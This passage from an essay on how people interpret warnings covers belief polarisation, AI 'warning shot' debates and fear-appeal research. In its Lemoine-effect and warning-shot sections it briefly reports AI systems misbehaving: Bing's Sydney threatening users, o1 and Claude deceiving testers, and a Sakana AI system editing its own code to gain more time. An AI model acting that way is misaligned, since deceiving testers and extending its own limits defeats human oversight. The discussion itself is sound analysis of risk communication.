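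So a messenger who gives a warning loses the most credibility with the people who most need to hear it. Gentzkow and Shapiro use the same mechanism to explain why news companies slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, because this makes them look reliable. An outlet whose readers think a technology is safe has a commercial reason to play down a real accident. In their model, outlets slant their reports less when readers get independent evidence of what happened.

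Independent confirmation should remove this sort of doubt but leave denial roughly unchanged. A doubter thinks the report is probably false, so a second witness gives him a reason to believe it. A person in denial is resisting what the news would mean for her, which doesn't depend on the number of witnesses. More witnesses may make the pretence harder to keep up, but she has the same motive for trying. An observer can therefore roughly distinguish doubt from denial outside a laboratory by checking whether disbelief falls over a week as confirmation comes in. This test fails if people have grounds for thinking that the witnesses are repeating one another or share an interest in the story.

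### When one event drives people apart

People who disagree sometimes each become surer of their own views after seeing the same evidence. Psychologists call this belief polarisation and have often treated it as irrational. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out when it is rational.

Two people who agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis have the same likelihood ratio, so they must shift their beliefs in the same direction. They can shift in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. Jern and colleagues imagine two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Both reason correctly, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and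 concludes that Jones is.

In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents became more certain that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues, who re-examined the study, suggest that the supporters may have thought that breakdowns are inevitable and a safe plant contains them, while the opponents may have thought that a safe plant hardly ever breaks down.

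Suppose, again with invented figures, that a supporter thinks a contained breakdown has a 30 per cent chance of happening at a safe plant and a 10 per cent chance at an unsafe one, because she expects most breakdowns at an unsafe plant to escape containment. If she was 75 per cent sure the plant was safe, learning of a contained breakdown should make her 90 per cent sure. An opponent might reverse the two probabilities, giving 10 per cent for a safe plant and 30 per cent for an unsafe one. His confidence that the plant is safe would then fall from 25 per cent to 10 per cent. The same report would widen the gap between them from 50 to 80 percentage points.

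In the most famous study of polarisation, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave people two invented studies on whether the death penalty deters crime, one on each side. Supporters became more convinced that it does, and opponents more convinced that it doesn't. Jern and colleagues assume that each participant thought most experts disagreed with them, and that when experts are wrong, bias makes their research no better than a coin toss. Under these assumptions, each participant has a reason to discount the unwelcome study. With the numbers Jern and colleagues chose, a supporter who started out 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters crime should end at about 88, and an opponent who started at 20 should end at about 12.

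Jern and colleagues say only that nobody can rule out such reasoning from what the studies measured, not that the participants reasoned that way. When they filled their models with randomly chosen probabilities, about 5 to 12 per cent of the trials produced divergence. Divergence therefore does not depend on one carefully picked case, but it is not the usual result. Their own experiment, however, suggested that people tend to revise their beliefs in the directions the models predict.

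The philosopher Kevin Dorst has a more basic objection. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), he points out that people can often predict which way their opinions will shift. On standard Bayesian assumptions a rational person cannot do that, because her present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs she might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. For example, the observer who began at 50 per cent expects an accident this year with a probability of 0.2. She will move to 75 per cent if it happens and drop to about 44 if it doesn't, and the weighted average of the two is 50. If she already knew that the year would leave her more worried, she ought to be more worried now. Dorst concludes that explanations like the one from Jern and colleagues cannot make *predictable* polarisation rational. His own account allows it, but only where the evidence is ambiguous and the right response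 to it is not obvious.

His objection suggests asking people, before an accident, how each possible outcome would change their view of the risk. A supporter of nuclear power might say that either a contained breakdown or a quiet year would reassure her. This is consistent only if another outcome, such as a serious leak, would lower her confidence enough to offset that reassurance. If nothing would, she has stopped treating events as evidence. The same goes for an opponent who takes every breakdown as proof of danger and every quiet year as luck.

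### Whether anyone can recognise a warning shot

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, applies a similar thought to AI. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, or people would call it a disaster, so one person can take the odd episode for a glimpse of catastrophe and another for a minor bug. Many people say they will worry about AI deceiving people once there has been a warning shot. Gwern thinks this is circular, because they will count an event as a warning shot only if it convinces them.

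Gwern's example is Sydney, the chatbot persona that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Since it could do neither, people found the threats funny, set them to music and made memes of them. Microsoft treated the behaviour as something to patch. Gwern thinks that early attempts at deception or escape will always look like this, because a system too weak to do harm will also look incompetent.

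People laughed at Sydney the way they laugh when a small child coldly threatens to kill them. They can laugh at the child because they know that nearly all such children grow into decent adults. Gwern observes that parents of a child with a severe developmental disorder might find the same story chilling, because they expect to care one day for a large, strong adult with a toddler's self-control. Nobody has watched earlier generations of AI grow up, so people have to supply their own expectation of what it will become, and that expectation largely determines whether they see Sydney as a joke.

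Gwern is right that an event doesn't determine its own interpretation. But someone can avoid circular reasoning by naming a specific event in advance and stating how likely it would be if AI were dangerous and how likely if it were not. If the event then happens, those estimates already fix how much they should update, and others can at least see if they go back on it.

Few people volunteer such commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes asking for one in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). At a conference where well-known researchers had been agreeing that human-level AI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One panellist chose Winograd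 schemas, puzzles in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then solved 50 to 60 per cent of them, and he was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90. Within months a paper reported about 70. His prediction still held, but later results could have proved it wrong, unlike the earlier talk of distant decades.

### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think feeble early cases make it harder to raise the alarm later. They describe this problem in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. On their account, the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and others dismiss it, correctly, given what the technology can do at the time. When the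 technology improves, the issue is hard to raise again because everyone has learned that only fools take it seriously.

The supplement gives other examples of alarms that led to no action. Bing's chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude deceived the researchers testing them. A system from the Japanese company Sakana AI tried to edit its own code to give itself more time for a task. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that these systems were weak and that nobody knows whether they were really scheming or doing something closer to playing a part. But they complain that people used to say exactly such events would make them worry.

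Lemoine's own case supports the effect less well than the others. Companies trained LaMDA and its successors on human writing, in which people often say they have feelings. Such a program is likely to claim feelings whether it has them or not, so the claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same holds for a much better program trained in the same way. People may therefore be right not to react when a tenth chatbot calls itself conscious, even if that chatbot is conscious. Developers have since made the claim even less informative by instructing their models how to answer. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to treat its own consciousness as an open question, and OpenAI, in its April 2025 guidelines, told its models not to make confident claims either way.

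An AI system deceiving a tester is some evidence of danger, because a system that would be dangerous with more ability is at least somewhat more likely to do it. It may be fair to dismiss the first instance, but it is a mistake to carry that dismissal over to a far more capable system, or to forget that the first instance was evidence at all. How often people make these mistakes is an open question. Yudkowsky and Soares say the effect applies to all alarms about AI, but they support this with a handful of examples chosen because they fit.

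### How small events add up

The natural reply to both arguments is that people don't need one conclusive event, because under Bayes' rule the likelihood ratios of independent events multiply. If several independent accidents each have a ratio of 3, the two observers from the start of this section revise their beliefs as follows.

| Accidents | Observer who began at 50% | Observer who began at 2% |
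|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 6% |
| 2 | 90% | 16% |
| 3 | 96% | 36% |
| 4 | 99% | 62% |
| 5 | more than 99% | 83% |

After five accidents the sceptic has nearly caught up. Much weaker evidence can also add up over time. Ten independent events, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, would raise his probability from 2 per cent to 54 per cent, even if he found none of them shocking.

The observer needs to remember earlier accidents. If he correctly judges each one minor but returns his estimate to 2 per cent before the next, it will rise only to 6 per cent each time, however many accidents occur. Gwern describes people doing this with Sydney, patching the problem after each episode, getting used to it and starting afresh.

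Worried people can make the opposite mistake by counting only the accidents. In the example, a year without an accident is evidence of safety, because it had a probability of 0.7 if the technology was dangerous and 0.9 if it was safe. The first observer, who started with a 50 per cent probability that the technology was dangerous, should raise it to 82 per cent after three accidents in ten years but lower it to about 24 per cent after only one. For the same reason, a list of AI systems behaving badly is hard to interpret without some idea of how many times testers tried to provoke bad behaviour and failed.

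The events also have to be independent. If ten users get the same chatbot to make the same threat, they have found one flaw, and an observer should count it as roughly one event.

### Smoke and fire alarms

A sceptic who did all this correctly might still not act if that meant going first. Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about this problem in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people can.

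Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is poor evidence of a fire. He cannot recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding that there was a fire, and he considers smoke coming from under a door a much better sign. Yet people who hesitate over smoke walk out when the alarm rings. He thinks this is because the alarm creates common knowledge: everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. In his view, people who sit and watch smoke mistake their worry about what others will think for uncertainty about the fire.

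His evidence is an experiment that Latané and Darley (1968) described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported it, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors told to seem unconcerned. In a third condition, with three genuine participants in the room, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the others said nothing even after smoke had filled the room.

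If each of three people had behaved as students did when alone, at least one of them would have reported the smoke in 98 per cent of groups. Only 38 per cent of the eight groups did. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to show clearly that being with others made people less likely to report the smoke. Yudkowsky says he has read several replications and variations with large effects, though he allows that the result might still fail to hold up.

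It is less clear why company had this effect. Yudkowsky blames embarrassment. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards a different explanation, in which people see that their neighbours are calm and infer that there is no danger. This is an ordinary use of evidence, and it goes wrong only because each person treats the others as independent witnesses when they are all copying one another, like the second news outlet in the earlier example. If this is what happened, the students needed information more than permission. Neither explanation involves denial, so the presence of other people is another innocent reason for inaction, along with ignorance, honest disagreement and helplessness.

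The original experiment also had no fire alarm, so it cannot show that alarms release people from this paralysis. Grace describes a filmed rerun in which an alarm also rang. The person who was alone still investigated, and the people sitting with actors still stayed where they were. A film is weak evidence, but this one bears more directly on Yudkowsky's claim than anything in the 1968 study, and it is evidence against it. In another film, people who heard an alarm mostly waited until someone in a high-visibility vest told them to leave. Grace suspects that alarms work largely by waking people and by carrying the authority of whoever runs the building.

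Yudkowsky's argument about AI rests only partly on psychology. He also claims that there will be warning signs before AGI, but that people will always be able to argue about them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, which some had expected to be a sign that general intelligence was getting close. He thought people mostly learned that a machine can play excellent chess using methods that are useful for little else. He thought that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, said more about AI in general because its methods were less specialised. But he admitted that neither he nor anyone else knew whether such a victory reliably comes ten years before AGI. Nobody can work out the likelihood ratio by counting cases, because there is only one planet to observe.

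He also doubts that experts would recognise the signs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These stories show that leading experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens, since people seldom retell the cases in which an expert's forecast was right.

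The record since then fits his claim about milestones fairly well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI systems have now done all of them, and none persuaded most people that AGI was close. This finding is narrower than his conclusion that there will never be a moment when people can act without fear of looking foolish.

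Grace rejects that conclusion because she thinks people rarely wait for such a moment with any danger. Scientists became concerned about the ozone layer and early DNA-splicing experiments through years of gathering evidence and arguing. A few people risked embarrassment, which made it easier for others to follow. She accepts that fear of looking frightened slows this process. But it can speed up gradually without any change in the technology, for instance when a respected scientist says publicly that he is worried.

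She also points out that people have to create fire alarms. Someone decided how much smoke should set off the detector and taught the people in the building to leave when they heard it. They decided this before there was any smoke, when nobody could accuse them of panicking.

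## Experiments on frightening messages

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which they vary how frightening a warning is and sometimes add instructions for avoiding the danger. These experiments are the most direct test of the too-much-fear hypothesis, although the participants were never as frightened as people in a real disaster.

### The dental lectures

The belief that strong fear backfires comes in large part from one experiment on dental hygiene. Janis and Feshbach (1953), in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, divided 200 American high-school students into four groups of 50. Three groups each heard a different illustrated lecture on dental care, all with the same advice. The most frightening lecture mentioned the unpleasant results of neglect 71 times, the middle one 49 times and the mildest 18 times. The most frightening one also included pictures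 of diseased mouths. The fourth group heard a lecture about the eye.

The students described how they cleaned their teeth a week before the lecture and again a week after it. Janis and Feshbach counted those who had moved towards the advice and subtracted those who had moved away from it. The mildest lecture produced a net gain of 36 per cent, or 18 students out of 50. The middle lecture produced 22 per cent and the most frightening one 8 per cent. In the group that heard about the eye, as many students moved away from the advice as moved towards it.

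Janis and Feshbach thought the frightened students had defended themselves against the lecture. Besides defensive avoidance, they described two other reactions, which *Appeal to fear in health care* lists as inattentiveness and aggressiveness. An inattentive listener's mind wanders, and an aggressive listener turns against the speaker and rejects her arguments.

The gains fall steadily from the mildest lecture to the harshest, so they do not form an upside-down U. They could be the falling side of one only if even the mildest lecture was at or past the peak, which would be odd for a talk that was mostly about brushing. The harshest lecture did not backfire, since its listeners still did slightly better than students who had heard nothing about teeth. The students reported their own habits, so some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

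Dental hygiene may also be an unrepresentative subject. When Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted later experiments into ten subject areas, frightening messages had the smallest average effect in dental hygiene, close to zero. The differences between subjects could be due to chance, but a result about toothbrushing is a poor basis for a general law about fear.

### The tetanus booklets

In a 1965 experiment, Leventhal, Singer and Jones measured whether Yale students went for a tetanus injection, which is hard to exaggerate. The students read either a more frightening or a less frightening version of a booklet about the disease. Some also received a plan, consisting of a campus map with the health centre marked, the times when it gave injections, and a suggestion that they look through their week for a convenient time to go.

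About 28 per cent of those who received the plan with a frightening booklet had the injection, compared with 3 per cent of those who read a booklet without the plan. The students were in their final year and must have known roughly where the health centre was, so the plan probably helped by turning a vague intention into a specific task. But the plan did not work by itself, as none of the students who received it without a frightening booklet went for the injection.

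Even with both, most students did not get the free injection, though they had good reason to think it would work. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) describes a later, less encouraging trial with the same vaccine, in which Sato and Takasaki used flipcharts to tell people about tetanus and added frightening content for some of them. The frightening content made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. Of the 54 articles in the review, only this one measured behaviour. The others mostly found that frightening messages improved attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change.

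### The average effect of a frightening message

Single experiments disagree so often that researchers rely on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Meta-analyses usually express each result as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. A positive *d* here means that the more frightening message moved people towards its advice.

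Witte and Allen concluded in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* that strong fear appeals persuade more than weak ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues later assembled the largest collection of studies at the time, with 248 samples from 127 articles and 27,372 people. For each sample, they compared the group that received the most frightening message with a group that received the least frightening one or none. Their outcome combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

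The average *d* was 0.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), a modest effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message ended up closer to its advice than 61 per cent of the comparison group, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

Because an average can hide failures, Tannenbaum and colleagues also divided the samples by the kind of message, the behaviour it recommended and the audience. They found no category in which frightening messages reliably did harm. The messages worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as having a vaccination (*d* = 0.43), than when they recommended a lasting change, such as regular exercise (*d* = 0.21). This suggests that a warning event may be more likely to produce a single vote or signature than to keep the public interested for years.

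None of this rules out Janis's curve, though, because these comparisons involve only two levels of fear.

### High fear against moderate fear

To test whether messages become less effective when fear is high, Tannenbaum and colleagues needed experiments with at least three levels of fear. Only 21 of the 248 samples qualified. They came from 11 articles published between 1965 and 2013, with 1,559 people in the high-fear groups and 1,626 in the moderate-fear groups. Janis's theory predicts that high fear works less well than moderate fear, while the rival linear theory predicts that it works better.

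Neither prediction held. The average difference was −0.05, close to zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that frightening content helps up to a point, after which adding more makes no difference.

The confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the data are compatible with a plateau, but also with a drop large enough to wipe out the average benefit of a frightening message, or a further gain nearly as large as that benefit. The experiments therefore don't support the too-much-fear hypothesis, but they don't disprove it either.

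The average also depends heavily on one sample. Ten of the 21 results favour moderate fear, nine favour high fear and two show no difference. Most of the differences are small, but *d* is −2.58 for the previously vaccinated students in Leventhal's tetanus experiment. The simple average of all 21 results is −0.06, and without that group it is +0.06.

That figure is hard to believe. If Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated it from the odds of having the injection, it would mean those odds were about a hundred times higher after the milder booklet. But few of the students had the injection, and Leventhal and his colleagues reported similar numbers for the two booklets. The figure may be a calculation error. Dropping it barely changes the conclusion, since both averages are near zero.

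The results also differ by far more than chance would explain. More fear seems to have helped in some experiments and hurt in others, and the average is a poor guide to which kind a new case will resemble. According to Witte's theory, more fear hurts when people have little confidence in the remedy. But an experiment by Chu, published in 1966, found nearly the reverse. With a weak remedy, high fear did much better than moderate fear (*d* = 1.06). With a middling remedy it did slightly worse (−0.18), and with a strong one somewhat better (0.36).

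### What a remedy adds

Across all of Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, frightening messages worked better when they assured people that the recommended action works or that they could manage it. Those messages had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages with no such assurance. The typical frightening message therefore helped a little even without the assurance.

The experiments compared here also differed in subject and audience. Some researchers avoided this problem by giving two groups the same frightening message and varying only what they said about the remedy. The table shows six examples from the same collection.

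| Recommended action | Effect of fear with a weak remedy or none | Effect of fear with a strong remedy | People in each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking help for bulimia | −0.60 | 1.40 | 22 |
| Giving up smoking | −0.01 | 0.81 | about 280 |
| Protection against HIV | −0.19 | 0.76 | 30 |
| Breast self-examination | −0.19 | 0.10 | 55 |
| Tetanus vaccination | 0.59 | 0.52 | about 45 |
| Regular exercise | 1.42 | 1.22 | 40 |

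In the first four experiments, frightening messages worked better when they offered a strong remedy. In the smoking experiment, by far the largest, a frightening message with a weak remedy had no effect, good or bad, as Rogers predicted when he multiplied threat by efficacy. The bulimia experiment looks more like the rejection that Buteau described, but with only 22 people, its result could easily be due to chance. In the last two experiments, the added assurance made little difference, perhaps because people already know that vaccines work and that they can take a walk.

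Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, pooled only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Six studies qualified. Increasing either one changed behaviour only when the other was high (*d* = 0.31 for threat, 0.71 for efficacy).

Together these figures suggest that frightening people without giving them a good remedy may backfire, making them behave worse than a mild warning would. The baseline is a score of 0 for people who receive a mild threat and a weak remedy. If a better remedy does nothing for people who feel little threat, those with a mild threat and a strong remedy also score 0. People with a severe threat and a strong remedy then score 0.31, and people with a severe threat and a weak remedy score 0.71 less, or −0.40.

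This estimate is rough, since the backfire shrinks to −0.30 if a better remedy helps by 0.1 even under a mild threat. Peters and colleagues did not report a reliable effect of threat when efficacy was low, but six studies may be too few to detect one. The estimate is the best support from the pooled experiments for Buteau's claim, but it applies only to people who have no remedy they trust.

Another meta-analysis, *The impact of vulnerability to and severity of a health risk on processing and acceptance of fear-arousing communications* (de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit, 2007), found little evidence that information about how well the remedy works changes the effect of the threat. The differences were between 0.09 and 0.14 and not statistically significant. Describing a harm as severe improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Telling people they were personally at risk improved intentions and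 behaviour, but not attitudes.

### Whether people need to trust the remedy or themselves

Researchers also disagree about which kind of efficacy matters. Most theories hold that frightened people need to believe both that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that they can take it (self-efficacy). Some researchers argue that leaving out one cancels the benefit of the other.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tested the two kinds of information separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. They counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. Telling people that the recommended action was effective made frightening messages work better. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference, and neither did telling them that it was ineffective. In one experiment of the latter kind, the message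 cast doubt on how well breast self-examination detects cancer.

According to Bigsby and Albarracín, Witte and Allen had earlier found that information about the remedy and about people's own ability had similar effects on behaviour, at 0.26 and 0.25. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does Heightening Risk Appraisals Change People's Intentions and Behavior?*, pooled a wider range of attempts to make people take a risk seriously. Those that also raised faith in the remedy had an effect of 0.38, and those that raised people's confidence in both the remedy and themselves had an effect of 0.98, though each figure comes from only seven or eight studies.

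These studies may have measured different things. Bigsby and Albarracín recorded what messages told people, while Sheeran and his colleagues selected cases in which people's confidence had risen. A smoker can read in a leaflet that quitting is easy and not believe it. Confidence in oneself may therefore matter a great deal but be hard to produce with a message, whereas people can simply accept a claim that a treatment works. Bigsby and Albarracín also reused more than half of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues had collected, so their result is not fully independent of the earlier ones.

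When a danger is public, a voter's confidence in herself matters little, because she cannot repair a power station or an AI system. She needs to believe that a proposed law would work and that enough other people would support it. Almost all the experiments, however, concern things one person can do alone.

### Defensive people who change anyway

An experiment that measures only intentions or behaviour can miss denial. Witte and Allen also examined defensive reactions, and found them strongest after very frightening messages that gave people little reason to believe they could protect themselves. On this point, the pooled evidence agrees with Witte's theory.

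The effect of defensiveness on behaviour is less clear. Blondé and Girandola gave some participants a more frightening message and found that it made them more defensive, in that they thought their own risk was lower than other people's. But it also turned them more strongly against the risky behaviour. Cho and colleagues followed smokers in four countries and asked how much the warnings on cigarette packets annoyed them. Those who felt more annoyed were slightly more likely to try to quit. People who complain that a warning is overblown may still be taking it in.

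*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) describes both studies and adds a new experiment. The researchers gave 230 people in Mexico and Chile a Red Cross online course on heart disease, cancer and other illnesses linked to habits. One version contained only the threat. The other two added practical help, such as how to do squats or judge a portion of vegetables, one before the frightening videos and the other after them.

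The versions did not differ significantly in how threatened, capable or defensive people felt, or in whether they intended to change. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference but could have missed a small one. Across all participants, those who tried not to think about the danger were less likely to intend to change, but those who thought the information was exaggerated (the measure of denial) were no less likely to. People with more confidence in the remedy and in themselves scored higher on denial, the opposite of what Witte's theory predicts.

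The denial score deserves little weight because it came from two questions whose answers did not correlate well and which, like Witte's questions, could also measure reasonable doubt. But the results suggest that avoiding thinking about a danger may be a bigger obstacle than disputing it.

### The dispute over what counts as evidence

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), who included several of the researchers behind the six-study analysis, criticized the use of fear appeals in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*. They concluded that the evidence does not support positive effects. They thought campaigns continue to use fear appeals because people find it obvious that scaring someone will make them change.

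Kok and his colleagues accept only experiments that measure behaviour, because people often fail to do what they say they intend. The experiments must also vary threat and efficacy separately, since an average can mislead if fear helps confident people and does nothing for, or harms, everyone else. Campaigners who look at the average may then frighten the people whom fear cannot help. Kok and his colleagues were thinking mainly of smokers, many of whom doubt that they can quit.

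Selective publication could make the average misleading too. If fear works only on confident audiences, researchers who test it on them will tend to get significant results and publish them, while those who test it on others will tend to find no significant effect and leave the study unpublished. Sterling found in 1959 that 97 per cent of published hypothesis tests reported significant results. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for signs of this problem and found none. Small studies, which are the easiest to leave unpublished, did not report systematically larger effects than big ones. But only 9 per cent of their articles were unpublished, and this kind of check is less reliable when true effects vary as much as they do here.

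At least seven groups of researchers published replies. In *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, White and Albarracín (2018) defended the claim that fear appeals change behaviour in the laboratory. Data from Tannenbaum and colleagues, who included Albarracín, partly support this claim. When messages stressed both how bad the harm was and how likely it was to affect the reader, the effect on behaviour alone was clearly positive, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.63. When messages stressed only how bad the harm was, the interval included zero.

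Malouff, in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, agreed that behaviour matters most and that experiments are valuable, but thought there were other ways to show causation. He also disputed the claim that smokers lack confidence, and said that prevention is important. Prevention matters because a message that cannot help a smoker quit might still keep a teenager from starting.

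Both sides accept that fear can work when it comes with a good remedy, so they disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. They differ on whether fear without a remedy is mildly useful, as the wider evidence indicates, or useless and possibly harmful, as the six strict studies indicate. For a warning event, this difference is what matters most, because few people who have just heard about an AI accident know of a remedy, and experts disagree about which would work. These people are more like smokers who doubt that they can quit than students who only have to walk to a clinic. Shocking them may achieve nothing if Kok and his colleagues are right, or a little if their critics are.

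### How frightened the participants were

In the 71 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues had a measure of fear, the frightening messages raised it by an average of one standard deviation (*d* = 1.00). That is a large difference between groups, but it doesn't measure how frightened anyone was in absolute terms. If the comparison group felt almost no fear, someone could score well above its average and still be only slightly afraid.

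The gap in measurement matters most for the comparison of high with moderate fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues could not tell whether extra fear stopped helping or whether the harsher messages failed to produce extra fear. If the messages failed, the experiments did not test the too-much-fear hypothesis and would show only that more gruesome pictures are not always more frightening.

Experiments on driving suggest that messages can frighten people without changing their behaviour. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 people. Researchers had measured fear in only 619 of them, and in that group the messages raised it a great deal, with a correlation of 0.64 between seeing the message and feeling afraid (a *d* of about 1.7). Yet in the larger collection of Tannenbaum and colleagues, messages about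 driving had an average effect of only 0.11 on what people thought, intended or did, and the true effect could be zero. Drivers often enjoy speed and think they are skilful, which makes it harder for fear to change their behaviour.

Most experiments also ended quickly. Of the 244 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify by timing, 194 had their outcomes measured on the day of the message, and only 27 were followed for more than two weeks. The average effects in those longer studies were no smaller, but the studies used different messages, so this is only weak evidence that the effects last. Laws usually take months or years to pass, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about whether fear lasts that long.

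### Messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested warnings about AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks. In October 2025, the team showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity).

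Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and did poorly in nearly every group, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six.

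Forced choices like these show which messages people prefer, but not how well any message works. One message has to rank last even if all 18 would persuade people. The survey also had no control group that saw no message, so it cannot show that warnings of extinction fail, let alone that they backfire. And calling a message compelling takes much less effort than contacting a politician, so people who choose a message might not act on it.

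Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly with terror management theory. They argue that talk of extinction reminds people of their own death, and that people protect themselves by dismissing such talk. If they are right, the most extreme danger is the one people refuse to consider, which is close to what Buteau had in mind. But they did not test this explanation, and other evidence gives it little support.

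The experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled did not reliably support any of the theory's predictions, although messages that mentioned death had a lower average effect when they asked people to give up a source of self-esteem (−0.11) than when they recommended one (0.39). Mentioning death does not generally seem to make people reject a warning, since these messages still persuaded people on average, both on the same day (0.16) and more than two weeks later (0.35).

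The survey itself also fits the theory badly. Weapons of mass destruction are clearly a reminder of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. In the discussion groups that accompanied the survey, people talking about children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots, and those deaths seem to have engaged them.

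A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which both experts and the public rated catastrophic risks from AI as improbable. A person who thinks a danger is remote will find a message about losing her job more compelling. In the terms used earlier, she disagrees with the warning and is not in denial about it. In Witte's theory, she stops at the first step, before fear plays any part. The remedy may also matter, because people can imagine a law to protect children from chatbots more easily than one that would prevent extinction.

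Warnings may also work best when they describe a threat to someone the listener loves. In Powell's small 1965 experiment, a threat to the listener's family was persuasive (*d* = 0.84), a threat to the listener himself had the opposite effect (−0.52), and a threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01). Each comparison involved fewer than 30 people, all of them men, so this is weak evidence. But it fits the Seismic survey, in which messages about children did well even among people without children.

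Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample in *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war. The film was very grim, yet they count it among those that moved the public. They explain that nuclear war was not abstract to its audience, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of other cities. That seems plausible, but it undermines the argument about death. If viewers could face the end of their own country once they could picture it, the trouble with messages about AI is that people find the danger hard to imagine or believe.

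An AI accident might supply the missing picture, but a survey of slogans can't show whether it would. A closer test of Buteau's claim would randomly assign people to read one of three accounts of an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. The accounts would describe increasingly severe damage, and half the readers of each would also learn of a specific proposal to prevent a repeat. The researchers would then ask readers whether they believed the account and whether they expected worse to follow. A month later, they would offer the readers a real petition to sign. The three accounts would have to be equally believable, and the researchers could perhaps achieve this by naming the same independent witnesses in each.

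## How individuals respond to real bad news and real disasters

Most participants in fear-appeal experiments read about dangers that had never affected them. Other researchers have studied people with a real reason to be afraid, such as the children of parents with a fatal inherited disease, savers in a collapsing market and office workers in a burning tower. Comparisons between such people are less reliable than an experiment, but these people felt real fear and their actions had real consequences.

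If too great a shock causes denial, we would expect people to reject bad news when it arrives. But people can also believe the news at first and gradually forget it, or escape harm and wrongly conclude that they were never in much danger.

### People who choose not to know

When James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced, he asked not to be told about one gene because of its link to Alzheimer's disease. In *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025) ask why a scientist would decline to learn a fact about himself.

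Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that few people at risk of Huntington's disease choose to take the genetic test for it before they have symptoms, although the test is perfectly predictive and costs little. The disease destroys nerve cells in the brain, usually from middle age, and has no cure. A child of someone who has it has an even chance of inheriting it, and the test can show decades in advance whether they did. People who had not taken the test were optimistic about their health and made decisions such as when to retire as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it decided differently.

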